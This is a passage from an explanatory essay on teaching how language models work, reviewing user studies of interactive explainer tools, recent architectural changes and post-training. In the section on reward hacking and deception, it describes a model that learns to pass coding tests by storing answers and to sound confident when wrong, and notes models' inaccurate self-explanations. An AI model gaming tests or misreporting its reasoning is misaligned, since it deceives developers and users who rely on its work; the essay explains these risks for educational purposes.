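The risk is easiest to see with Nanda's tests. They check the code, and passing them was reasonable evidence of understanding when the learner had to write it. An AI assistant that can read the test results can keep correcting a layer until 100 percent of the values match, while the learner watches. Learners could already copy ARENA's published solutions, but they had to look them up and knew they were copying. With an assistant, a learner can more easily mistake agreeing with an explanation for being able to produce one.

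Learners can restore the check while still using the assistant. They can write each layer before asking for help, or predict the next number or array shape before running a line. They can also have the assistant plant a bug, such as a missing mask or an `=` where `+=` belongs, and then find it from the test results. This makes the exercise harder and gives them practice in debugging that they would otherwise hand over to the assistant.

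### Videos first or code first

The main argument for starting with explainers is that they take less time than coding a network. MAIA's participants need two hours to prepare for discussions about AI safety, and those discussions don't require working code. People who intend to code also benefit from knowing roughly what a transformer does before they worry about its array shapes. Karpathy recommends that viewers of the GPT video watch the makemore videos first.

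Nanda and Smith want learners to focus on "actually writing code and playing around with the things", because people really come to understand these things by dealing with unexpected practical problems. For example, a learner can understand from a video that the gradient contributions from several paths add up and still write a program that overwrites one of them by using `=` instead of `+=`.

These positions conflict less than they seem, because the videos take little time. Even for a future researcher who needs 17 hours for the ARENA exercises up to induction heads, watching two hours of 3Blue1Brown first adds only about 12 percent. The larger risk, which Nanda warned about, is spending months on preparation before writing any code. A full coding course is harder to justify for people who don't plan to do research. Those who are unsure could try the micrograd video, which needs only basic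 Python and takes an evening or two.

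## What learners knew when they were tested

ARENA judges its courses largely by participants' ratings and job offers, which are weak evidence of what anyone learned. Three research teams have instead tested people's knowledge after they watched a video or used a browser tool or an interactive article. All three recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for pay.

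### Transformer Explainer against a blog post and 3Blue1Brown

Cho and colleagues compared their tool, Transformer Explainer, with two resources that beginners commonly use, Jay Alammar's blog post on GPT-2 and 3Blue1Brown's transformer videos. They randomly assigned 90 people to three groups of 30, one for each resource. All the participants had expressed interest in how text-generating AI works and rated their understanding of it as low. The researchers cut anything irrelevant to the study's learning goals from the blog post and the videos, so that each resource took about 30 minutes. Participants could spend up to 45 minutes.

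They then answered seven multiple-choice questions without the material in front of them. Two covered attention, and the others covered text generation, the overall architecture, tokens and embeddings, the MLP layer, and sampling settings such as temperature. The questions were general, such as "Why use multiple heads in attention?"

The Transformer Explainer group got 154 of 210 answers right (73.3 percent), or about five out of seven per person. They did significantly better than the blog readers and the video viewers, whose averages appear only in a chart. Both comparisons have a p-value of 0.021, meaning that a lead this large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time if the tool were no better than the other material.

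The tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only an advantage of the tool. Two-sided tests would double the p-values to about 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the main result narrowly holds.

The results for single topics are weaker. Transformer Explainer users scored higher than the blog readers on sampling settings, which they could change with a slider, and higher than the video viewers on the overall architecture. Their lead on attention narrowly missed statistical significance. They did comparatively badly on the MLP layer, the only topic the tool has no interactive view for.

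Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, or 30 percent, for failing simple questions about their material, rushing the quiz or spending five minutes or less on the material. It is sensible to leave out people who didn't try, but doing so after participants had been placed in groups may have affected the comparison. The simple questions differed between groups, so a harder check in one group would have left it with more attentive members. The researchers don't report how many people were excluded from each group.

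The other decision was to shorten the videos. MAIA's participants watch about two hours of 3Blue1Brown, starting with neurons and gradient descent, while the viewers in this study watched about half an hour, all of it on transformers. Their low score is a reason for caution about short excerpts, such as the one in the Harvard and Berkeley policy syllabuses, but it doesn't measure how much people learn from the whole series.

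### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets people without programming experience try two interpretability methods. The tool works with open models such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which runs on a remote server.

One of the methods is the logit lens. A transformer normally applies its output matrix only to the vectors from the last layer, to score the possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. PatchLens displays the results as a grid with a row for each prompt token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the highest-ranked token.

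The other method, activation patching, moves a vector from one prompt to another:

1. The user enters two prompts that differ only in the landmark. One is about the Eiffel Tower and the other about the Colosseum, and both break off just before the name of the city. The model completes them with "Paris" and "Rome".
2. In the grid for the first prompt, the user clicks on the cell for "Tower" in layer 20. Its highest-ranked token is "France", and "Paris" is third.
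3. The user drags this cell onto the last token of "Colosseum" in the same layer. The model runs the second prompt again with that one vector replaced.
4. The model now answers "Paris".

Meng and colleagues' causal tracing works on the same principle. The patch shows that this vector was enough to change this answer, but not that the model stores the location only there or that the same layer would matter for other prompts.

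Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned people without formal AI training to one of the two tools and analysed the results of 61 of them, 32 with PatchLens and 29 with Transformer Explainer. The test had 13 four-option questions about how chatbots produce text, what they can remember between conversations, and why they state false things. One question asked what a user gets when they ask a model why it gave a particular answer. The correct option was newly generated text, which may sound plausible but is not a record of the model's internal steps.

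PatchLens users got 7.44 questions right on average and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. Guessing would give 3.25. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. The two tools may have been equally effective, or Transformer Explainer may have been better by more than two questions, but PatchLens is unlikely to have been more than slightly better.

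A study of this size could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.20 questions. The smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so reliably detecting a difference of one question would take about 2.2² × 61 ≈ 295 people.

Part of the gap may come from the wording of the test. The correct answer to one question is that the model's "weights" don't change when a user includes examples in a prompt, but the PatchLens tutorial doesn't use the word "weights". Without this question, the gap shrinks from 1.22 to 0.91.

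Another question has a debatable answer key. It asks how a chatbot without web search produced a correct answer. The expected answer is that it generated text from patterns in its training and looked nothing up. One of the options marked wrong is that it applied facts and rules memorised during training. Someone who knows the research by Nanda's team could reasonably choose that option, because the team concluded that Pythia has to memorise each athlete's sport separately and called the process a lookup. PatchLens users may have found it especially tempting because they had just watched place names appear in the middle layers. Together with a question on why models can read only a limited amount of text, these two questions account for nearly two thirds of the gap.

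The groups differed more in how they used the tools. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Nine Transformer Explainer users ran no prompts, and nearly all the prompts the others ran just added words to the default sentence. This is surprising because 26 of the 30 Transformer Explainer users in Cho's study had named interactivity among the tool's most helpful features, and many mentioned typing their own text.

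The difference is partly due to the design. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests a variation to try after each exercise. In one exercise, users ask the model to complete a sentence about a favourite colour they supposedly mentioned earlier, which shows that the model has no information about them beyond the prompt. One participant repeated the exercise with a favourite pet and then with their mother's name. This is a small version of the experiments that make up interpretability research, but no question on the test measured skill at designing them.

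Almost half of the Transformer Explainer users complained of unfamiliar terms or missing background, compared with about a tenth of the PatchLens users. The PatchLens users more often had trouble operating the grid. Lincroft and colleagues suggest teaching the architecture first and letting learners intervene in a model afterwards. That order seems sensible, but they haven't tested it.

### Google's interactive articles against PDFs and no tutorial

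*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) was the largest of the three studies, with 605 adults in the United States. It used four interactive articles from Google, on fairness, diversity, the assumptions built into datasets, and language models. Some participants worked through an article, some read a PDF version of it, and some received no tutorial. Each participant had one topic and answered questions about it before and after.

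The questions described situations based on real incidents, such as a recruitment system that ranked women lower, and asked participants to identify the problems and choose remedies. Article readers improved on fairness, diversity and datasets. The table gives the average scores for two of these topics.

| Topic | Interactive article | PDF | No tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity, before and after | 69% → 81% | 60% → 74% | 63% → 71% |
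| Fairness, before and after | 47% → 77% | 41% → 70% | 39% → 75% |

On fairness, the group without a tutorial improved the most, by 36 percentage points, probably because the questions before and after were different. The fairness group first had to find the one false statement about police microphones that detect gunshots, and it is easy to look for a true one by mistake. Afterwards, they had to tick the true statements about an algorithm that rates delivery drivers. On this part of the test, the group without a tutorial went from 25 to 69 percent.

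The same problem probably explains the result for language models, where scores fell in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. But the first questions were about a system that summarises scientific papers, and the later ones about a lawyer who drafts a court document with ChatGPT. If the lawyer questions were harder, scores would fall whatever participants had read. Giving half the participants the questions in the opposite order would have distinguished between the two explanations.

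The article also matched the test only loosely. According to Lincroft and colleagues, the language model article lets readers hide a word in a sentence and see which words a model predicts are likely to fill the gap. The test questions were about when a lawyer should check a chatbot's work, so a reader could understand the article perfectly without scoring any higher.

Comparing the groups with each other avoids some of these problems, because the change in questions affects every group. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison with a regression that adjusts for each person's first score. Compared with article readers, PDF readers scored 1 percentage point lower and people without a tutorial scored 4 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The abstract's claim that interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy" therefore rests mainly on improvements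 within groups, and the group without a tutorial also improved.

One result favours the articles. On questions about the three topics they had not studied, people without a tutorial scored 14 points lower than article readers with the same score on their own topic. PDF readers scored 6 points lower, which was not a significant difference. But it would be odd if an article on fairness helped more with other topics than with fairness. The people without a tutorial may instead have made less effort, as they earned $2 instead of $4 for a shorter session.

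### Feeling informed and being informed

All three teams also asked participants to rate themselves, and the ratings often didn't match the scores. In Cho's study, the video viewers rated their understanding about as high as the Transformer Explainer users did, but scored as low as the blog readers on the quiz. One viewer gave themselves 4 out of 5, then admitted during the quiz to not remembering the details. Cho and colleagues suspect an "illusory understanding", in which a coherent story feels clear at the time but people remember little of it. A quiz taken without the material also tests memory, so some viewers may have understood the explanation and then forgotten the terms.

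In the PatchLens study, PatchLens users scored lower on the test than Transformer Explainer users but rated themselves slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 against 3.30. The difference in ratings was not significant. To compare ratings with scores, Lincroft and colleagues converted a rating x to (x − 1) / 4, so 3.45 becomes 61 percent. Averaged over the topics, PatchLens users rated themselves 4.8 percentage points above their scores, and Transformer Explainer users rated themselves 10.5 points below theirs. The conversion is only a convenience, because a rating of 3 does not necessarily correspond to half the answers being correct.

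PatchLens users overestimated their knowledge most on the topics where they scored lowest, including the difference between a model sounding confident and being correct. Someone who confuses the two might take a model's account of its own reasoning at face value, which would be a serious handicap in a discussion about deceptive AI.

In both groups, people who rated themselves higher overall tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. But 15 of the 61 participants gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics, and there was no clear evidence that people could tell which topics they understood.

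In Zhao's study, the self-rated AI literacy of people who read the interactive article about language models rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5, although their test scores had fallen. They were rating general statements such as "I can operate AI applications in everyday life", so their ratings could rise without any change in what they knew about language models.

Lower confidence can also be a good sign. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to 13 philosophy graduate students. Some students, who had been the most confident at the start, became less confident that they could explain how a model writes text. The researchers interpret this as the students gaining a more realistic view of their own knowledge, which is plausible, but they didn't test what the students knew.

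A reading group will therefore learn little by asking whether everyone understood the videos. It would learn more by having members answer a few questions without notes at the start of the meeting. Three of Cho's video viewers asked for quizzes or activities during the video for the same reason.

### Who took the tests, and what they left out

| | Cho and colleagues | Lincroft and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
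|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 90 | 61 | 605 |
| People left out of the analysis | 38 of 128 | 9 of 70 | 7 of 612 |
| Test before the material | No | No | Yes, with different questions |
| Group without any material | No | No | Yes |
| Test weeks later | No | No | No |

Cho and colleagues designed Transformer Explainer, chose and edited the material it was compared with, and wrote the quiz. Three instructors helped them, but two were co-authors. One of Zhao's co-authors works at Google Research, and Google made the articles.

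Lincroft and colleagues also tested their own tool, using questions written alongside its tutorial, and it did worse than Transformer Explainer. This is somewhat reassuring about Transformer Explainer, because its makers were not involved in the test. Earlier evidence also supports interactive tools in general. Lincroft and colleagues report that users of *TransforLearn*, an interactive transformer tutorial from 2023, answered most conceptual questions more accurately than readers of a blog tutorial.

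Nobody can tell how much the two transformer tools taught, because their users took no earlier test and weren't compared with an untaught group. If participants in the PatchLens study guessed evenly among the four options whenever they didn't know an answer, the Transformer Explainer users' score of 67 percent would mean that they knew about 56 percent of the answers (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.67). They probably knew some of those answers before using the tool. Of the study's 61 participants, 52 used generative AI at least several times a week, and one question only asked them to pick out a chatbot as an example of generative AI.

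Paid participants may also behave differently from students who choose to study AI safety. The PatchLens researchers excluded four people who had submitted the entry survey repeatedly, changing their stated AI background until they qualified. Most volunteers in a reading group would have no reason to do this.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports a study of learners closer to the safety audience. In sessions of about an hour, 18 computer science undergraduates tried a tool that explains the results of interpretability methods. The novices among them answered 95 percent of the questions correctly and the experts answered all of them, so the questions were evidently too easy to show differences in understanding.

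The best-supported finding is that after less than an hour with Transformer Explainer, most beginners can pick the right answer to most general questions about how a language model produces text. Picking an answer is easier than giving an explanation, and one of Cho's participants seems to have realised this, comparing the outline they could now draw to "a children's drawing of the solar system in crayon". This level of understanding may be enough for a policy course.

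The questions in the three main studies would not have revealed the misunderstandings that cause trouble in interpretability. Cho and colleagues deliberately left out the detailed mathematics. Nobody asked learners whether the digit network's first layer detects edges, whether king − man + woman lands on "queen", or whether a single neuron recognises Michael Jordan. The researchers didn't test anyone after a Distill article, a code-along course or the complete 3Blue1Brown series. Every test came straight after the material, but participants in an eight-week reading group need to remember the basics for two months.

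It is also unclear whether this knowledge changes how people use AI. In the university's announcement of the study (Georgia Tech, 2026), Cho says that understanding next-token prediction "helps users avoid taking its outputs as absolute", but the study didn't measure this. The effect would matter if it were real, since more than 563,000 people had used Transformer Explainer by the time of the announcement.

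The research Lincroft and colleagues cite on this point is mixed. In one study, a short lesson on how a language model works and where it fails didn't make people less likely to accept wrong recommendations, and it made them more likely to ignore correct ones. In another, a two-hour workshop made students better at rephrasing their questions and judging the answers. The workshop may have worked better because it was longer or because its lessons were closer to the behaviour the researchers measured.

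## What the explainers leave out about current language models

The models in these explainers are several years old. Transformer Explainer and Nanda's notebook use GPT-2, from 2019, and Sanderson counts the parameters of GPT-3, from 2020. Developers have since changed parts of the transformer, and they now do much more training after a model has learned to continue text. Most explainers barely cover that later training, although much of AI safety is about it.

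### What has changed since GPT-3

Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, compares the designs of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He finds recent models surprisingly similar to GPT-2, but three differences would confuse someone who learned from the 3Blue1Brown videos.

Most newer models keep track of word order with rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's position. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to each token's embedding. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) and the angle is 30 degrees per position. The query at position 5 turns by 150 degrees and the key at position 3 by 90, so their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 it is also 0.5, because only the distance between the tokens matters. Real queries and keys contain many such pairs of numbers, and each pair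 rotates at its own speed.

Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new one. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads and 128 numbers in each key and value, so it stores 2,359,296 numbers per token. If every eight heads shared one set, it would store 294,912. Sharing would also reduce the number of matrices in Sanderson's parameter count from 384 to 216 per attention layer. Each head would still have its own query matrix, so heads in the same group could attend to different tokens. Raschka counts 65 of 101 models that use this method or a close relative in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*.

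Mixture-of-experts layers replace the single MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router, usually a small matrix that scores the experts, picks a few of them for each token. The French company Mistral released the weights of one such model on 29 October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it has about one trillion parameters but uses only four of its 128 experts at a time, plus one that is always active. The model therefore uses about 52 billion parameters, or 5 percent, in each step.

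Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) combines all three changes. The table compares it with GPT-3, using figures from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026).

| | GPT-3 | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 96 | 48 |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 30.5 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 175 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Position | Vector added to the embedding | Rotation of queries and keys |
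| Query heads per layer | 96 | 32 |
| Key and value heads per layer | 96 | 4 |
| MLP part of each layer | One network | 128 experts, 8 used per token |

By these numbers, the experts contain about 95 percent of the model's parameters, whereas GPT-3's MLP layers contain two thirds of its parameters. Each token uses a sixteenth of the experts, so if the experts have E billion parameters and the rest of the model has R billion, then E + R = 30.5 and E/16 + R = 3.3, which gives E ≈ 29.0. In such a model, Sanderson's Michael Jordan neuron could add the basketball direction only if the router sent the token "Jordan" to that neuron's expert.

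The neurons have changed too. The model in *EngGPT2* (2026), like many others, uses SwiGLU, in which a neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth curve similar to ReLU and multiplies the results. If one sum measured "Michael" and the other "Jordan", the neuron would output 0.73 for the full name and 0 for either name alone, without the bias of −1 that Sanderson had to assume. This makes an AND gate easier to build, but it isn't evidence that trained models contain one.

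Most of what the explainers teach still applies. Current models turn tokens into vectors, add each layer's output to a residual stream, compare queries with keys, and output a probability for every possible next token. But the rule that a token can draw on all earlier tokens does not always hold within a layer. In Google's Gemma 3, five out of every six attention layers cover only the most recent 1,024 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that differs more from the explainers, with 40 layers divided into an encoder and a decoder, and a compressed form of attention in all but two layers.

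Raschka's articles are good explainers for this material. *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* illustrates grouped-query attention and related methods, and his online catalogue, *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures*, has diagrams of 111 designs. He mostly explains how each model differs from older ones, so his articles work best for readers who already know GPT-2.

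### Training after next-token prediction

The first stage of training, pretraining, produces a base model that continues text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When the base model is given a sentence to continue about who was president of the United States in 2006, it names George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A version with further training answers the question in two sentences and stops. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it has three main parts.

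Fine-tuning on instructions uses example prompts with good responses. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but developers count only the tokens of the response. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.02, and gradient descent raises those probabilities.

Learning from human feedback is useful when people can recognise a good answer but can't write a formula for one. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One response reads like an encyclopedia, and the other describes people who built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. A person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every response a score r. It predicts the choices with the sigmoid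 σ, the same function that Sanderson's digit network uses:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If the simple explanation scores 2 and the other 0.5, the predicted probability that people prefer the simple one is σ(2 − 0.5) ≈ 0.82. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the language model close to the fine-tuned model, developers subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times a measure of the distance between the two models' probabilities. With β = 0.1, a reward of 5 at a distance of 10 becomes 4, while a reward of 5.5 at a distance of 20 becomes 3.5.

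Direct preference optimisation needs less compute than the full method and trains on the preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Lambert estimates that it achieves 80 percent or more of the full method's results. He also notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI systems instead of people. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges responses against a list of written principles.

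Reinforcement learning on tasks uses a program to check the result, so it needs no judge. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the correct one, and for a coding problem, it runs tests. Lambert dates the method's name to 2024 and credits DeepSeek's R1 model with popularising it in 2025. This training can take a lot of computing. For Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, it took about 28 days on 224 graphics processors, and the model was still improving when the developers had to stop.

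### Where reward hacking and deception come in

In pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text, which its outputs can't change. In reinforcement learning, the model's own output earns the reward, so training makes any behaviour that raises the score more common, whether or not the developers wanted it. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task.

Suppose a model is trained to write programs that pass a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 40 percent of the time. A program that just stores the answers passes 90 percent of the time, but at first the model tries this in only 1 percent of its attempts. If each round of training makes the model's mix of attempts match the mix among its previous successes, the share of cheating rises to 2.2 percent after one round, 37 percent after five and 97 percent after ten. This can happen even if nobody rewards cheating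 on purpose and the model has no intention to cheat at the start.

Lambert describes rewards of this kind as exact, in contrast to the learned reward model, which only approximates what people want. This is fair for a sum with one right answer. But tests only approximate whether a program works, and the example depends on a program being able to pass its tests without working.

Deception can arise in a similar way with human or AI judges. A judge who can't check a claim may prefer a confident answer to one that admits doubt. The reward model learns this preference, and the language model then learns to sound confident even when it is wrong. The training method alone doesn't settle whether such a model is trying to deceive anyone. Training can also produce unintended goals. The maze-solving network that one ARENA group studied had learned to pursue something that correlated with reward in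 training but wasn't what its developers wanted.

Pretraining still matters for these problems, because a base model is trained on a great deal of text by people who lie, and it can write lies itself. Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds. Lambert thinks it mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, but he leaves open whether large amounts of reinforcement learning also teach new ones. If it does, developers can't rule out a dangerous ability by testing the base model or filtering its training text.

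Someone who knows only the introductory videos would find this argument hard to follow. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) calls human feedback "just as important" as pretraining but spends only a few sentences on it. The video explains that workers flag unhelpful or problematic predictions and that their corrections change the model's parameters, but it leaves out the reward model. A viewer therefore has no reason to suspect that a language model could learn to produce answers that score well but don't satisfy users.

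Better introductions to post-training exist. *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains fine-tuning, human feedback and Constitutional AI without mathematics, and would suit a policy course. Karpathy's video introduction to language models for a general audience runs for more than three hours, and reaches post-training after about an hour and reinforcement learning after about two. Readers who want the formulas can start with RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, the first in Lambert's free course on post-training.

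### The chapter on training that 3Blue1Brown promised

At the end of chapter 7, in August 2024, Sanderson announced that the next chapter would be about training. It would cover the cost function for language models, fine-tuning with human feedback, and scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with more parameters, data and computing power. The short lesson with the passage on human feedback came out that November, but it introduces the transformer chapters and doesn't replace the one he promised.

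In June 2026 Sanderson began a series called "Compression is Intelligence" with *Reinventing Entropy*. According to Boing Boing's *How Claude Shannon used his wife as a language model in 1950*, it explains that predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent. To estimate how far English could be compressed, Shannon, the founder of information theory, had his wife Betty repeatedly guess the next letter in a book.

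The equivalence rests on code lengths. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol with probability p, so a symbol expected half the time takes 1 bit and one expected a quarter of the time takes 2. If A makes up half of a text and B and C a quarter each, the average is 1.5 bits per letter. Someone who wrongly expects C half the time and A a quarter of the time will use 2 bits for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, which averages 1.75 bits. This second average is the cross-entropy, and the extra 0.25 bits come from the wrong beliefs.

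Part 2 of the series, *But what is Cross-Entropy?* (July 2026), explains that price. The website places it directly after chapter 7. A language model's training loss is a cross-entropy with natural logarithms, so the loss of 3.02 in Elhage's experiments corresponds to about 4.4 bits per token. The lesson therefore covers the first of the three promised topics and some of the probability that Nanda and Smith ask for. Human feedback and scaling laws apparently still had no chapter in the series when the lesson came out.

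### "It only predicts the next word"

Sanderson and Sun define a large language model as a function that predicts the next word of any text. This correctly describes the output, but it needs a qualification for chatbots. After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities also reflect what earned a reward, so they no longer estimate how a text from the internet would continue.

Saying that a model predicts the next word misleads people when they conclude that it considers nothing beyond that word, because good predictions often require more. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of asking what someone who studies the stars is called. To choose between "A" and "An" at the start of the answer, the model needs information about the later word "astronomer".

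Training can produce this kind of foresight even though it scores predictions one token at a time. Attention lets later tokens use the vectors of earlier ones, so a prediction error at the end of a line sends gradients back to the vectors at its beginning. If information stored there helps predict a word seven tokens later, gradient descent strengthens the parameters that store it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such information in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and its second line ended in "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. They had expected it to improvise until it needed a rhyme.

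They had traced these features with a transcoder of 30 million features, so they then checked the result by changing the activations in the original model:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model also changed words in the middle of the line to lead up to "habit".
- When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", the last word changed only if they did this at the line break. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
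- When they added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the added word in 70 percent of cases.

The last experiment shows that the features can control the ending, even when that breaks the rhyme. One of the published successes ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word. Suppressing a feature gives better evidence of what the model does on its own, because it removes something that was already there.

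TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* contrasted the finding with the belief that AI models only predict the next word. The two are compatible, because Claude still produced the line one token at a time. The experiments contradict only the idea that the model has no internal representation of later words.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or the transcoder had missed the plan. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why heads at the end of the line attend to the line break. Above all, the plan covers a single line of verse, so it isn't evidence that a model pursues a goal over a long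 conversation, which is what people worry about with scheming AI. Anthropic has published a shorter account of the poem experiments for general readers, which would go well with Sanderson and Sun's lesson in an introductory course.

The same study gives a reason not to settle such questions by asking the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel routes, one estimating the sum as roughly 92 and the other working out that the last digit had to be 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and to describe addition by separate processes. Its description resembles explanations in its training data and need not match its own calculation.
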